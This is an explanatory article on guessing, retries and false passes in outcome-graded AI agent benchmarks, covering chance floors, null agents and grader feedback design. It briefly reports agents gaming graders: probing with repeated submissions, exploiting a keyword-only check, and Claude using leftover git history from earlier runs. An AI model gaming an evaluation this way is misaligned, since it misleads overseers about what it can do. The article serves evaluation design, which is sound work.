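# Retries, repeated submissions and lucky guesses in outcome-graded AI agent evaluations

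## How outcome graders accept and judge submissions

An AI agent is a language model working inside a software loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Researchers measure what agents can do by giving them tasks whose results can be checked, such as fixing a bug in a program, finding a secret string on a vulnerable computer, or changing a customer's flight booking. Each task has an environment, which is the files, programs, databases or web pages the agent can act on, and a grader, which is the procedure that decides whether the agent passed.

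Evaluations usually use an outcome grader, which judges only the submitted answer or the final state of the environment, not the steps that led there. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which the grader compares the agent's final outcome with a correct one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. A grader that required particular steps would fail good work. However, an outcome grader gives two agents with the same answer the same mark, even if one worked it out and the other guessed.

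For example, a task might ask which of a retail firm's five branches, in Bath, Derby, Hull, Leeds and York, sold the most, and provide a database with a year of sales records. A competent agent queries the database, adds up each branch's sales, compares the totals and submits the correct answer, "Derby". The grader uses exact match, which passes a submission only if its text is identical to the stored answer. An agent that never opens the database and names one of the five branches at random passes 20% of the time.

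That 20% is the task's chance floor, the score an agent without the tested ability would get under the same submission rules. Evaluators can measure it with a null agent, a trivial program that gives a random, empty or fixed reply. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive behavioural experiments, uses a script with no language model that presses a random valid key on every trial. It scores the script with the same code as the real agents.

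### What the grader checks

Exact match is the strictest answer check, and it is often too strict. If the target is "Derby", it rejects "the Derby branch", which is right. A looser check searches the reply for the correct text. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), offers both this check and one that extracts the answer with a search pattern, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. Searching for "Derby" anywhere in the reply accepts "the Derby branch", but also "Bath, Derby, Hull, Leeds or York" and "certainly not Derby". Zhu and colleagues include both weaknesses, listed answers and negations, on their checklist for benchmark designers. Inspect's numeric match rejects "60%" when the target is 60, because the percentage could also mean 0.6, so a task author who wants to accept it has to supply both forms. When correct replies vary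 too much for string comparison, some evaluations use a second language model as the judge.

Programming tasks are usually graded with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the agent's code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a code repository and a description of an issue, then edits the repository, and unit tests run on the edited code. A test is visible if the agent can read or run it while working, and hidden if only the grader can. An agent can run a visible test as often as it likes to check its work without submitting anything.

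Capture-the-flag tasks come from computer-security competitions. The task's author hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful break-in should reach it, and the agent passes by submitting that string. The grader's code is nearly the same as in the branch task, but the answer space, the set of answers a guesser could reasonably consider, is different. It contains five answers in the branch task and, for a long random flag, more than any agent could try.

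A state check grades what the agent changed rather than what it claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used this principle in *τ-bench*, which simulates customer-service desks for a shop and an airline. Their grader compares the final database with the only correct one, and also checks the agent's messages for required pieces of information. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, requires the exact changes specified and no incorrect additional ones. The branch task could also use a state check if it told the agent to enter the winner in a field of the firm's database and the grader read that field at the end. The agent would not hand in an answer separately, because its submission would be whatever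 the field contained when it stopped.

### Runs and submissions

Evaluators use "attempt" to mean either a run or a submission, and the two affect a score differently. A run is one independent try at a task from a fresh start. A submission is one answer or piece of work handed to the grader, and a run may contain several. In UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's standard agent, three attempts means three submissions within one run, and the default is one. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, ten attempts per task means ten runs, with no limit on flag submissions in each run.

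A software bug can confuse limits in much the same way. The version notes in UK AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* say that, until a correction in May 2026, the code used each challenge's limit on turns (cycles of agent action) as its limit on submissions. A challenge meant to stop the agent after, say, twenty turns would have allowed it twenty submissions.

The branch task shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a guesser gets five runs with one submission in each. Every run starts afresh, so a name that failed in one run is as likely as any other to come up in the next. On average 20% of the runs pass, however many there are. The other figures depend on how the evaluator combines the runs. The probability that at least one of *k* runs passes is pass@k, and for five blind guesses it is 67%. The probability that all *k* runs pass is pass^k, and here it is about 0.03%.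 Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a firm needs the same task to succeed every time; pass@k comes from code generation, where one working program among several candidates may be enough. They estimate both from *n* recorded runs of which *c* passed:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)  and  pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all tasks, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. The formulas go through every group of *k* runs that one could draw from the record and count the groups with at least one pass, or with nothing but passes. Two passes in ten runs of the branch task give a pass@2 of 38% and a pass^2 of 2%.

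Suppose the guesser can make all five submissions in a single run, and the grader replies "right" or "wrong" after each. Such a reply is called correctness feedback, which can also take the form of a score or a list of failed tests. The guesser crosses off each rejected name, so its chance of having found Derby rises by 20 percentage points with each submission and reaches 100% at the fifth. Every run therefore passes, and pass@k and pass^k are both 100% for any *k*, even though pass^k is meant to expose unreliable agents and this one cannot read a sales table.

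The result also depends on which submission counts. Under first-submission scoring, a run passes only if its first submission is correct, so the guesser again passes 20% of the time, whatever the grader replies. Under last-submission scoring, a run passes if its final submission is correct. A guesser that gets replies stops when it reaches Derby and always passes, while one that gets no replies has no reason to stop there and passes 20% of the time. Under any-submission scoring, a run passes if any submission is correct, so a guesser that submits all five names always passes, with or without replies. Withholding feedback therefore doesn't protect a small answer space under any-submission scoring.

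All of this assumes that each run really starts fresh. Anthropic reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the log of code changes, left over from earlier runs. If a note reading "Hull rejected" survived in the branch task's environment, the next run would begin with four candidates. Leftover files make runs that the evaluator counts as separate more like one long run with many submissions.

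### Three routes to an undeserved pass

An agent that can't analyse sales data can still pass the branch task by luck, by using the grader's replies to search for the answer, or by submitting wrong work that the check accepts. Each route depends on a different evaluation rule, and tightening one rule may leave the other two routes open.

The form of answer a task requires affects how likely a lucky guess is to pass. If a task asks only which of five city branches had the highest sales over a year, a blind guess passes about 20% of the time. If it also asks for that branch's total sales to the penny, a blind guess has almost no chance. Running the first task many times would reveal the 20% rate but not reduce it. That rate assumes a guesser with no preferences. Leeds is the largest of the five cities, so a guesser that favours big cities would pass more than 20% of the time if the answer were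 Leeds, and less if it were Derby. An agent that mistakenly adds up only January's sales can also pass, if Derby led both in January and over the whole year.

Guided search depends on the submission rules: what the grader reveals, how many submissions it accepts and which of them counts. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer by reconsidering its own answer without new information from outside. A grader's "wrong" is such information. In the branch task, it rules out one candidate in five, and the agent can use it without understanding sales.

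The third route is the false pass, in which wrong work satisfies the grader, and whether this happens depends on the pass criterion. The reply that lists all five branches passes a text search but fails an exact match. State checks can also produce false passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full mark in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent might issue a refund without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the correct state. Limiting the agent to one submission doesn't prevent false passes, since the first submission can be one. Extra submissions make them more likely, because an agent that gets replies can keep altering its work until the faulty check accepts it.

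Zhu and colleagues divide the problem differently, into outcome validity and task validity. An evaluation has outcome validity when a positive result truly indicates that the agent completed the task, and task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. A false pass violates outcome validity. A lucky guess of "Derby" is harder to classify. Their checklist puts guards against guessing under outcome validity, but the answer is correct and the grader is right to accept it. The problem is that the correct answer doesn't show that the agent has the ability, which by their definitions sounds more like a failure of task validity. The label matters less to a designer than the remedy, and a more accurate check will not catch a correct guess.

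### When a retry belongs to the task

Retrying can be legitimate. Programmers run their tests, read the failures, edit the code and rerun the tests. Analysts circulate a draft, hear from a colleague that the figures leave out returned goods, and revise it. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect gives this reason for allowing several submissions, using the example of an engineer who tries to fix a bug several times while tests report success or failure. Allowing that engineer only one untested patch would measure a narrower skill than the job requires.

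The deciding factor is whether the agent would get the same feedback where it will be used. In the branch task it would not, because a manager who asks which branch sold most does not know the answer and so cannot tell the agent that it is wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, make the same objection to experiments that use the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, since someone who already has those answers has little reason to use a model to find them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, classify correction methods on this basis. They call a method unrealistic if it uses information that real applications lack, such as the correct answers, and realistic if it could run in practice, as with a code interpreter that returns error messages.

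The branch task has realistic feedback of its own. The database returns an error if the agent misspells a column name, and the agent may notice that its five totals do not add up to the figure in the firm's annual accounts. This feedback helps an agent repair a faulty query but does not let it rule out the branches one by one.

The same grader reply can be realistic in one task and artificial in another. A login page tells an intruder whether a password is right, so a grader that replies only "right" or "wrong" suits a password-guessing task. But many login pages also lock the account after a few failures, and an evaluation that omits the lock gives the agent more tries than the real system would. In programming tasks, an agent can fairly run the project's existing tests, since a developer usually has them too. But a grader that reports which tests failed from a set written only after the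 repair gives the agent help that no developer would have had.

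## Working out what guessing or doing nothing would score

A pass rate of 30% is hard to interpret without the chance floor, which is the pass rate expected from guessing. For each task, the designer estimates how many answers a guesser could plausibly try, then uses the submission rule to calculate the probability of passing. The sum of these probabilities is the number of tasks a guesser would pass on average. The designer then runs null agents, which make no real attempt at the task, through the real grader, because graders sometimes accept replies that the estimate didn't count.

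### Sizing the answer space

An answer format usually allows far more answers than are worth trying. A text box accepts any string, but a guesser asked which of five branches sold the most would only choose among five names. If the question is how many of those branches beat last year's sales, only the six whole numbers from zero to five make sense.

The grader's tolerance can further reduce the number of distinct guesses needed. Suppose a task asks for the Derby branch's annual sales, and the guesser knows only that a shop of that size takes between £100,000 and £1 million a year. That range contains about 90 million possible answers, counted to the penny. If the grader accepts any figure within 5% of the true one, about two dozen well-spaced guesses cover the whole range, and a single guess passes roughly 4% of the time.

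The designer needs to know the share of a guesser's replies that the grader would accept, which can be much larger than one divided by the number of possible answers. Zhu and colleagues found customer-service tasks in τ-bench that required a text as short as "4" in the agent's reply. If the grader searches the reply for that text, any reply containing the digit passes. A random ten-digit number contains at least one 4 about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% chance of guessing a yes/no question correctly.

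### The formulas for repeated guesses

Let *p* be the chance that one guess passes. If the guesser makes *k* independent guesses, each misses with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This formula applies to separate runs, where the guesser may repeat a name that has already failed. With five options and three guesses, it gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

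A guesser that remembers its earlier submissions does better, because it never tries the same answer twice. With *N* equally likely answers, the first guess misses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. If it does, *N* − 1 answers remain and the second misses with probability (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1), and so on. In the product of these fractions everything cancels except (*N* − *k*)/*N*, so the chance of a pass is

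*k*/*N*.

With five options and three different guesses, the chance that all three miss is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/5, so the guesser passes 60% of the time. If the grader accepts *c* of the *N* answers, the chance of passing within *k* different guesses is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*). The same formula estimates pass@k from recorded runs.

The gap between 49% and 60% matters only when the answer space is small. With a thousand equally likely answers and three guesses, both formulas give 0.3%, because a guesser rarely repeats an answer by accident. For large answer spaces, a designer can multiply the chance that one guess is right by the number of guesses.

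If an agent makes *k* different guesses among *N* equally likely answers in one run, its chance of passing is *k*/*N* when any correct submission counts. The chance is the same when only the last submission counts, if the grader tells the agent whether each guess is right. Without that feedback, the chance under last-submission scoring is still 1/*N*.

### Adding up over a whole evaluation

Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks. Twenty have a yes/no answer, thirty have ten plausible answers each, and fifty have answers that can't be guessed, such as a long random string. With one submission per task, a blind guesser passes on average half of the yes/no tasks and a tenth of the ten-answer tasks, or 10 + 3 = 13 tasks in total. The table compares this score with the scores under two ways of allowing three tries.

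| Tasks | One submission | Three separate runs, any pass counts | Three submissions in one run, with right-or-wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yes/no | 10 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 30 with ten plausible answers | 3 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 50 unguessable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total expected passes | 13 | 25.6 | 29 |

Three submissions more than double the floor, and most of the increase comes from the second. Two submissions with replies give 20 + 6 = 26 expected passes, since a guesser told that "yes" is wrong knows the answer is "no". The third adds three more, all from the ten-answer tasks. A designer who wants retries could therefore allow one submission on the yes/no tasks and three on the rest, which would lower the floor to 19.

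These totals are averages, and single runs will vary around them. With one submission per task, the standard deviation of the guesser's total is √(20 × 0.25 + 30 × 0.09), or about 2.8 tasks, so a guesser may pass 8 tasks in one run and 18 in another. An agent that passes 17 of the 100 tasks in one run has therefore not clearly beaten guessing, even though its score is above the floor.

### Guessers that know something

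Both formulas for repeated guesses assume that the guesser has no reason to prefer one answer to another, but a language model nearly always has such a reason. It may favor "yes" for questions like "Is there a problem with this file?" and round numbers for made-up exercises.

Suppose that, over many tasks like the branch task, the guesser's favourite answer is right 50% of the time, its second choice 20%, its third 15%, and the remaining two 10% and 5%. Submitting in that order, it passes 50% of tasks with one submission and 85% with three, while a blind guesser passes 20% and 60%. In general, if a guesser submits its *k* most likely answers, its chance of passing is the sum of their probabilities. That sum is at least *k*/*N*, because the *k* largest of *N* numbers average at least as much as all *N* do. A guesser with mistaken preferences can score below *k*/*N*, but a designer can't count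 on that, so the uniform floor is best read as a minimum.

The same adjustment raises the expected guessing score on the 100-task evaluation. If 14 of the 20 yes/no answers are "yes", a guesser that always says "yes" passes 14 of those tasks instead of 10. If its top guess is right on a quarter of the ten-answer tasks, and one of its top three is right on half of them, the expected number of lucky passes rises from 13 to 21.5 with one submission, and from 29 to 35 with three.

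Partial work also narrows the answer space. An agent that queries the database badly might still rule out seven of ten candidates. It then passes a third of the time with one submission, and every time with three submissions and a reply after each. The two extra submissions raise its pass rate by 67 percentage points, but raise the pass rate of a guesser that has ruled out nothing by only 20. The floor therefore understates how much extra submissions help agents that have partly solved a task, and these are often the agents an evaluation is meant to separate from fully competent ones.

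One way to measure an informed floor is to give the model under test the question and the submission rule but no access to the environment. In the branch task, it would have to answer without opening the database. Its score then comes from background knowledge, guessing habits or a memorised answer, none of which shows that it can analyse sales records.

### Running null agents

The arithmetic relies on the designer's assumptions about what a guesser might submit and what the grader would accept. Running null agents tests both assumptions. CogArena uses one that presses keys at random, and other simple designs expose different faults.

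A random agent picks one of the plausible answers on each task, under the same submission rule as the real agents. In the 100-task evaluation, its average over 25 runs should fall within about one task of 13. If it averages 17, some task accepts more replies than the designer counted. An agent that gives the same reply to every task, such as "yes", reveals a lopsided answer key, and can also reveal a grader that checks for a superficial sign of success. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, had such a grader. In one type of attack, the intruder sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause, then infers secret data from the delay. The grader only checked that the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this had overstated performance by 32.5%.

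An empty agent, which submits nothing, passes any task whose starting state already satisfies the grader. Another null agent always replies "this task is impossible". Designers sometimes include impossible tasks to test whether an agent notices, and this agent passes all of them without checking whether they can be done. Similarly, the grader for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". If a grader searches the reply for the correct answer, a third null agent should list every candidate answer, or print the whole database if it can.

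If neither a null agent nor its environment has any randomness, the agent passes the same tasks in every run, so one run is enough to measure it. A do-nothing agent's pass^k is then the same for every *k*, while a blind random guesser's falls quickly towards zero as *k* grows. Pass^k therefore reduces credit for lucky guesses but not for tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

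Zhu and colleagues turned checks of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They collected 78 benchmarks that eight large AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and narrowed these to 17 that test agents on multi-step tasks. They drew the checklist items from good practice in those benchmarks, faults that earlier researchers documented, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. According to ddkang's summary for general readers, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist has 43 items.

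Several checklist items deal with guessing, each for a type of grader. For text searches, besides the guard against listed answers, the checklist calls for a correct answer complex enough to prevent guessing. For state checks, it calls for a correct final state complex enough that a trivial change won't produce it, for example because it involves several interdependent variables. For tasks that end in a single answer after many steps of reasoning, it calls for minimising the chance of success by random guessing, an item Zhu and colleagues credit to FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Separate items call for checking trial runs for odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks and pass hard ones, and for reporting the scores of trivial agents.

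Zhu and colleagues then scored ten open-source benchmarks on the items, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven of the ten had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, received the point for reporting how a trivial agent scored, and it used a search engine as that agent. The original publications for the other nine gave no measured floor to compare scores with.

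The checklist has no numerical standard for guessing, which limits its use here. GAIA and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, both received the point for resistance to guessing because their correct answers were judged complex enough. That may well be true of each benchmark as a whole, but a benchmark with mostly complex answers can still include some that are easy to guess. A designer who adds up each task's guessing probability gets a figure that others can check, and can see which tasks contribute most to it.

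### The agent that did nothing and passed

The checklist's best-known result is that an agent that does nothing can pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks. In these tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and declines, so the correct final database is identical to the starting one. An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes the many tasks of this kind that don't require particular text in the reply.

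Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, which correspond to 19 of the 50 airline tasks and 7 of the 115 retail tasks in the original release. They also tested an agent that prints all the data it can reach, which scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. That agent doesn't change the database either, so it passes the same tasks as the do-nothing agent, plus a few whose required text appears somewhere in the data. Both agents' scores stay the same for any *k*, under both pass@k and pass^k. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, which is less than the do-nothing agent's 38%.

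Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%, which is the most it could add to an agent's score. Real agents act, and sometimes grant refunds they should have refused. Passing every task that requires no change would earn at least 38%, and the GPT-4o agent scored less than that, so it must have failed some of them. Its score combines correct bookings, correct refusals and cases where it made no change because it got stuck or gave up, and the state check doesn't distinguish between the last two.

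This is also why dropping the refusal tasks would be a poor fix. A customer-service agent has to be good at refusing improper refunds, and an evaluation without such tasks would favour an agent that grants every request. The evaluation lacks a way to distinguish a reasoned refusal from inaction.

### Whether τ-bench has been repaired

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench, mostly for a different fault. *SABER* (2025), which proposes safeguards for the steps in which an agent changes data, found that wrong answer keys and underspecified tasks held scores down artificially, and introduced a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or wording. A second *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned set of the remaining 26. The excluded tasks had faults such as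 answer keys that required a cancellation the policy forbids, or requests for flights on past dates.

Sierra, which maintains the benchmark begun by Yao and colleagues, included many such corrections in a new version, τ³-bench, in March 2026. It drew on outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and on changes suggested by users, including Anthropic. Sierra reports that the updates fix incorrect expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the evaluation criteria. The original code is still online, labeled as outdated.

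None of these corrections clearly removes the do-nothing passes. Tighter criteria might remove some of them, but Sierra's announcement doesn't include a score for an agent that does nothing. Correcting the answer key doesn't help by itself, because such an agent still passes every task where the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the grader checks nothing else.

Removing the 24 tasks that the Princeton page flags could even raise the do-nothing agent's score. If all 19 tasks it passed were among those flagged, it would score zero on the remaining 26, but if none were, it would score 19 out of 26, or 73%. Running the agent once on the remaining tasks would show where in that range its score falls.

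Until someone publishes that run, the 38% remains a useful reference for scores on the original airline tasks. The Princeton leaderboard for those tasks lists thirteen agents with accuracies from 21.3% to 58.8%, four of them below 38%. For those four, accuracy alone provides no evidence that they can do the job, though they aren't necessarily less capable than a program that does nothing, since some of their failures come from attempts to do it.

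### Lowering the floor through the answer

A designer can often lower the floor by asking the agent to report more of what the task already requires it to work out. In the branch task, an agent that has added up all five branches' sales can also rank them. There are 120 possible orders, so one blind guess passes 0.8% of the time and three different guesses pass 2.5% of the time. In the 100-task evaluation, asking for the exact figures behind the yes/no questions, instead of yes/no answers, would cut the expected lucky passes from 13 to 3 with one submission and from 29 to 9 with three.

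The stricter the required answer, the more ways a competent agent can fail on format. It may compute the right total but write it in thousands or leave out the pence. This is why the checklist includes stating the required format in the task description. A designer should also avoid adding parts that follow from one another. If an answer must give both the winning branch and its city, requiring the city doesn't make the answer harder to guess, because the city follows from the branch.

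Refusal tasks need a different fix, because the correct outcome is to change nothing. One option is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and to give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. The two requests might differ only in whether the ticket is refundable. An agent that does nothing fails the allowed request and one that grants everything fails the forbidden one, so neither gets credit. Pairing also lowers the scores of agents that try to apply the policy. An agent that handles each request correctly 80% of the time, independently, passes 64% of the pairs, so scores on paired and unpaired versions of a benchmark are not comparable.

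### Lowering the floor through repetition

Some questions have only two possible answers, and a designer can't add more without testing something else. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions among its 191 tasks, which ask agents to break encryption schemes and other cryptographic algorithms. The agent writes an attack script, and the grader runs it in a "security game", a formal contest against a program that holds the secrets. In some games the script must recover a secret key, which is practically impossible to guess. In others it sends two messages, receives an encrypted version of one of them, and must say which it was, so a random guess wins half the time.

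For these two-answer games, Fluri and colleagues run the script in 20 independent games, each with new secrets, and accept it only if it wins at least 17. The chance that a guesser manages this is the number of ways to win 17, 18, 19 or 20 games out of 20, divided by the 2²⁰ equally likely sequences of wins and losses:

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013.

Repetition lowers the chance of passing by guessing from 50% to about one in 800, which Fluri and colleagues give as roughly 0.1%.

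Extra submissions raise that floor again, but slowly. Because the secrets are new each time, the guesser learns nothing from a rejected script about the next set of games, so the formula for independent guesses applies even within a single run when the guesser gets replies. Ten submissions would give a guesser a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0013)¹⁰, or about 1.3%, and a hundred would give about 12%. Fluri and colleagues count a scheme as broken if either of two independent runs produces a working attack, so the floor there is about 0.26%.

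These small chances add up over a benchmark. For 142 of the algorithms, Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack, or only of attacks too slow to run. If all of these had a two-answer game that a guesser could choose, blind guessing would break 0.4 of them on average under the two-run rule, and 1.8 if each had ten submissions in a single run. Many have no such game, so the real figures are lower. The five models tested broke between 6 and 12 of the schemes at full strength. Guessing can't explain that under the actual rule, but with ten submissions it could have accounted for a noticeable part of the lower results.

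A designer who wants to allow ten submissions can compensate by requiring more wins. The table compares a guesser's chance of passing with that of a real attack that wins 90% of its games.

| Wins required out of 20 | Guesser, one submission | Guesser, ten submissions | 90% attack, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 87% |
| 18 | 0.020% | 0.20% | 68% |
| 19 | 0.0020% | 0.020% | 39% |

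Requiring 18 wins lowers the guesser's chance of passing in ten submissions to 0.2%, close to its chance in one submission under the original threshold. It also rejects about a third of attempts by an attack that wins nine games in ten, although such an attack will usually pass within a few submissions. Weaker attacks are rejected more often. A script that wins 75% of its games has found a real weakness, but it reaches 17 wins out of 20 only 23% of the time.

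Playing more games avoids much of this trade-off. If the grader ran 100 games and required 66 wins, a guesser would pass about 0.09% of the time, slightly less often than under the 17-out-of-20 rule, while the 75% attack would pass about 98% of the time. Each submission would need five times as much computing, which matters if an attack script takes minutes or hours to run. When extra games take little computing, adding more of them works better than raising the threshold on a small number.

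## Choosing what the grader tells the agent after a failed submission

The floors calculated so far assume the grader replies "right" or "wrong", or doesn't reply at all. A more detailed reply helps a competent agent repair its work, but it also helps an agent that is guessing. In some tasks, three submissions with detailed replies can help a guesser as much as a hundred with a bare "wrong".

### Kinds of reply

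The grader reveals least if it doesn't reply, or if it sends the same acknowledgement after every submission, such as "answer saved". If it says only "right" or "wrong", the agent can rule out one answer with each failed submission. A score, such as seven tests passed out of ten, also lets the agent compare two submissions and keep the change that raised the score. A list of failed tests shows which part of the work is at fault, and if it includes the expected outputs, it may show the agent what to write instead.

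*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of feedback on code, compares replies from opposite ends of this range. In one condition, the model gets its earlier program back with a note that it is "uncertain whether it passes". In another, it gets a line from an online judge, a service that runs submitted programs against stored tests. The line gives a verdict, a test number and a score, such as a time-limit failure at test 6 with 25 points out of 100. After a compile error, the model gets the compiler's full output.

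Some evaluations end the run as soon as a submission is correct and otherwise let the agent continue. An agent that knows this rule and is still running after a submission can conclude that the submission was wrong, even if the grader sends no message. Stopping on success also makes last-submission scoring equivalent to any-submission scoring, because a correct submission is always the last one.

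Even the no-feedback condition in *Beyond the Verdict* depends on the grader's verdict. In every condition, the researchers ask for a revision only if the program lacks full marks, and they stop at the first revision that gets them. A request to refine the program therefore means that it failed, although the no-feedback note calls the result uncertain. A model that doesn't know the procedure can't infer this, but it still benefits because it never gets the chance to break a correct program.

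To withhold feedback completely, an evaluator has to send the same message after right and wrong submissions, let the run continue after both, and take about as long to reply to each. If a grader runs ten tests in order and stops at the first failure, a reply after two seconds instead of forty suggests that an early test failed.

### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose a task asks for the six-digit code to a locked file, and only the grader has the code. There are a million candidates, from 000000 to 999999. If the grader returns only "right" or "wrong", guessing the code takes about half a million submissions on average and a million at worst.

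If the lock takes one digit at a time and confirms each before moving on, ten tries are enough for each digit and 60 for the whole code. If it takes whole codes but marks each of the six positions right or wrong, ten submissions are enough. The guesser submits 000000, 111111 and so on, notes which positions each one gets right, and combines the correct digits.

If the grader replies "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, an agent can find the code within 20 submissions. It does this by always submitting the middle of the remaining range, so that each reply removes about half of the candidates.

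How much a grader's feedback narrows down the answer depends on how evenly the possible replies divide the remaining candidates, not on the reply's length. If an agent guesses the middle of a million possible numbers, "wrong" rules out only that number, while "lower" rules out about half of them.

Graders rarely tell an agent to guess higher, but partial credit can give it the same information. Suppose a grader asks for the Derby branch's annual sales and gives more points the closer the answer is. A guesser can then learn from two submissions whether to go up or down. Tasks with several parts have a similar weakness. A set of ten yes/no questions has 1,024 possible answer sheets, so a guesser told only that a submission is wrong may need 1,024 submissions. If the grader reports how many answers are correct, the guesser can change one answer at a time, see whether the total rises or falls,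 and finish within 11 submissions.

### Counting the answers a guesser can reach

A designer can put an upper limit on what any kind of reply is worth to a guesser. Let *r* be the number of different replies the grader can give to a failed submission, and *k* the number of submissions allowed. Consider a guesser that knows nothing about the answer and makes no random choices. Its first submission is always the same. If that fails, the grader can give *r* different replies, which lead to at most *r* different second submissions. Each of those can fail with *r* different replies, so there are at most *r*² third submissions, and so on. Over *k* submissions the guesser can reach at most

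1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*k* − 1)

different answers, and it passes only if one of them is correct. A guesser that makes random choices is a mixture of guessers that don't, so its average chance of passing can't exceed the best of theirs.

If the grader says only "wrong", there is one possible failure message, so *r* is 1 and the sum is *k*. The chance of guessing correctly among *N* equally likely answers is then *k*/*N*. If the grader says "higher" or "lower", *r* is 2 and the sum is 2^*k* − 1. This is 524,287 for 19 submissions and 1,048,575 for 20, so an agent needs 20 submissions to be sure of finding the right code among a million.

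The table applies the formula to a task with ten tests, all of which a submission must pass.

| Reply to a failed submission | Different replies (*r*) | Answers reachable in 3 submissions | In 5 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" or "wrong" | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Fewer than half passed, or half or more | 2 | 7 | 31 |
| Number of tests passed (0 to 9) | 10 | 111 | 11,111 |
| List of failed tests | 1,023 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |

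The designer calculates the chance floor by multiplying these counts by the chance that the best single guess passes. If that chance is 0.05%, a guesser with three submissions passes at most 0.15% of the time when the grader says only "wrong", and at most 5.6% when it reports the number of tests passed. For the Derby sales figure, a grader with a 5% tolerance accepts about one guess in 25, so a guesser with three submissions passes 12% of the time after a bare "wrong" and up to 28% after "higher" or "lower".

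The count is an upper limit that a guesser often can't reach. A grader that marks each digit of a six-digit code right or wrong can give 63 different failing replies, so the formula allows a guesser to succeed within five submissions. The guesser still needs ten in the worst case, because each submission tests only one digit per position. A list of failed tests likewise helps only an agent that can work out what to change. For free-text replies, such as a compiler's output, *r* is so large that the formula sets no useful limit.

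The formula counts only what an agent learns from the grader, not what it learns from the environment.

### Lessons from reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they reuse a test set. They learn something about the test data from each score. If they keep adjusting their model to raise the score, the model starts to fit quirks of the test set, and the score overstates how well the model would do on other data.

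Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) derived a limit by the same kind of counting in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything a researcher has learned from the test set fits in *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* possibilities for what they learned, and so at most 2^*b* analyses that could follow. If each of these would mislead with probability at most β on fresh data, the chance that the researcher's next analysis misleads is at most 2^*b* × β. They also propose a procedure that keeps the replies short. It compares a result on the researcher's own data with the result on the test set, returns only a confirmation if the two are close, and otherwise returns a figure with random noise added.

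*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which teams submit lists of predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. It describes an attack that needs no understanding of the data. A competitor submits many random lists of yes/no labels, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and builds a final list by majority vote among them. In the paper's simulation, 4,000 of the 12,000 labels counted towards the leaderboard. The final list scored much better than chance on the leaderboard, but only at chance on the other 8,000 labels.

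Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. They prove that it works by counting the submissions a competitor could reach, as in the formula above. Repeated scores add little to the count, so the leaderboard's worst-case error grows much more slowly with the number of submissions. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so ordinary competitors would have lost little from the less detailed feedback.

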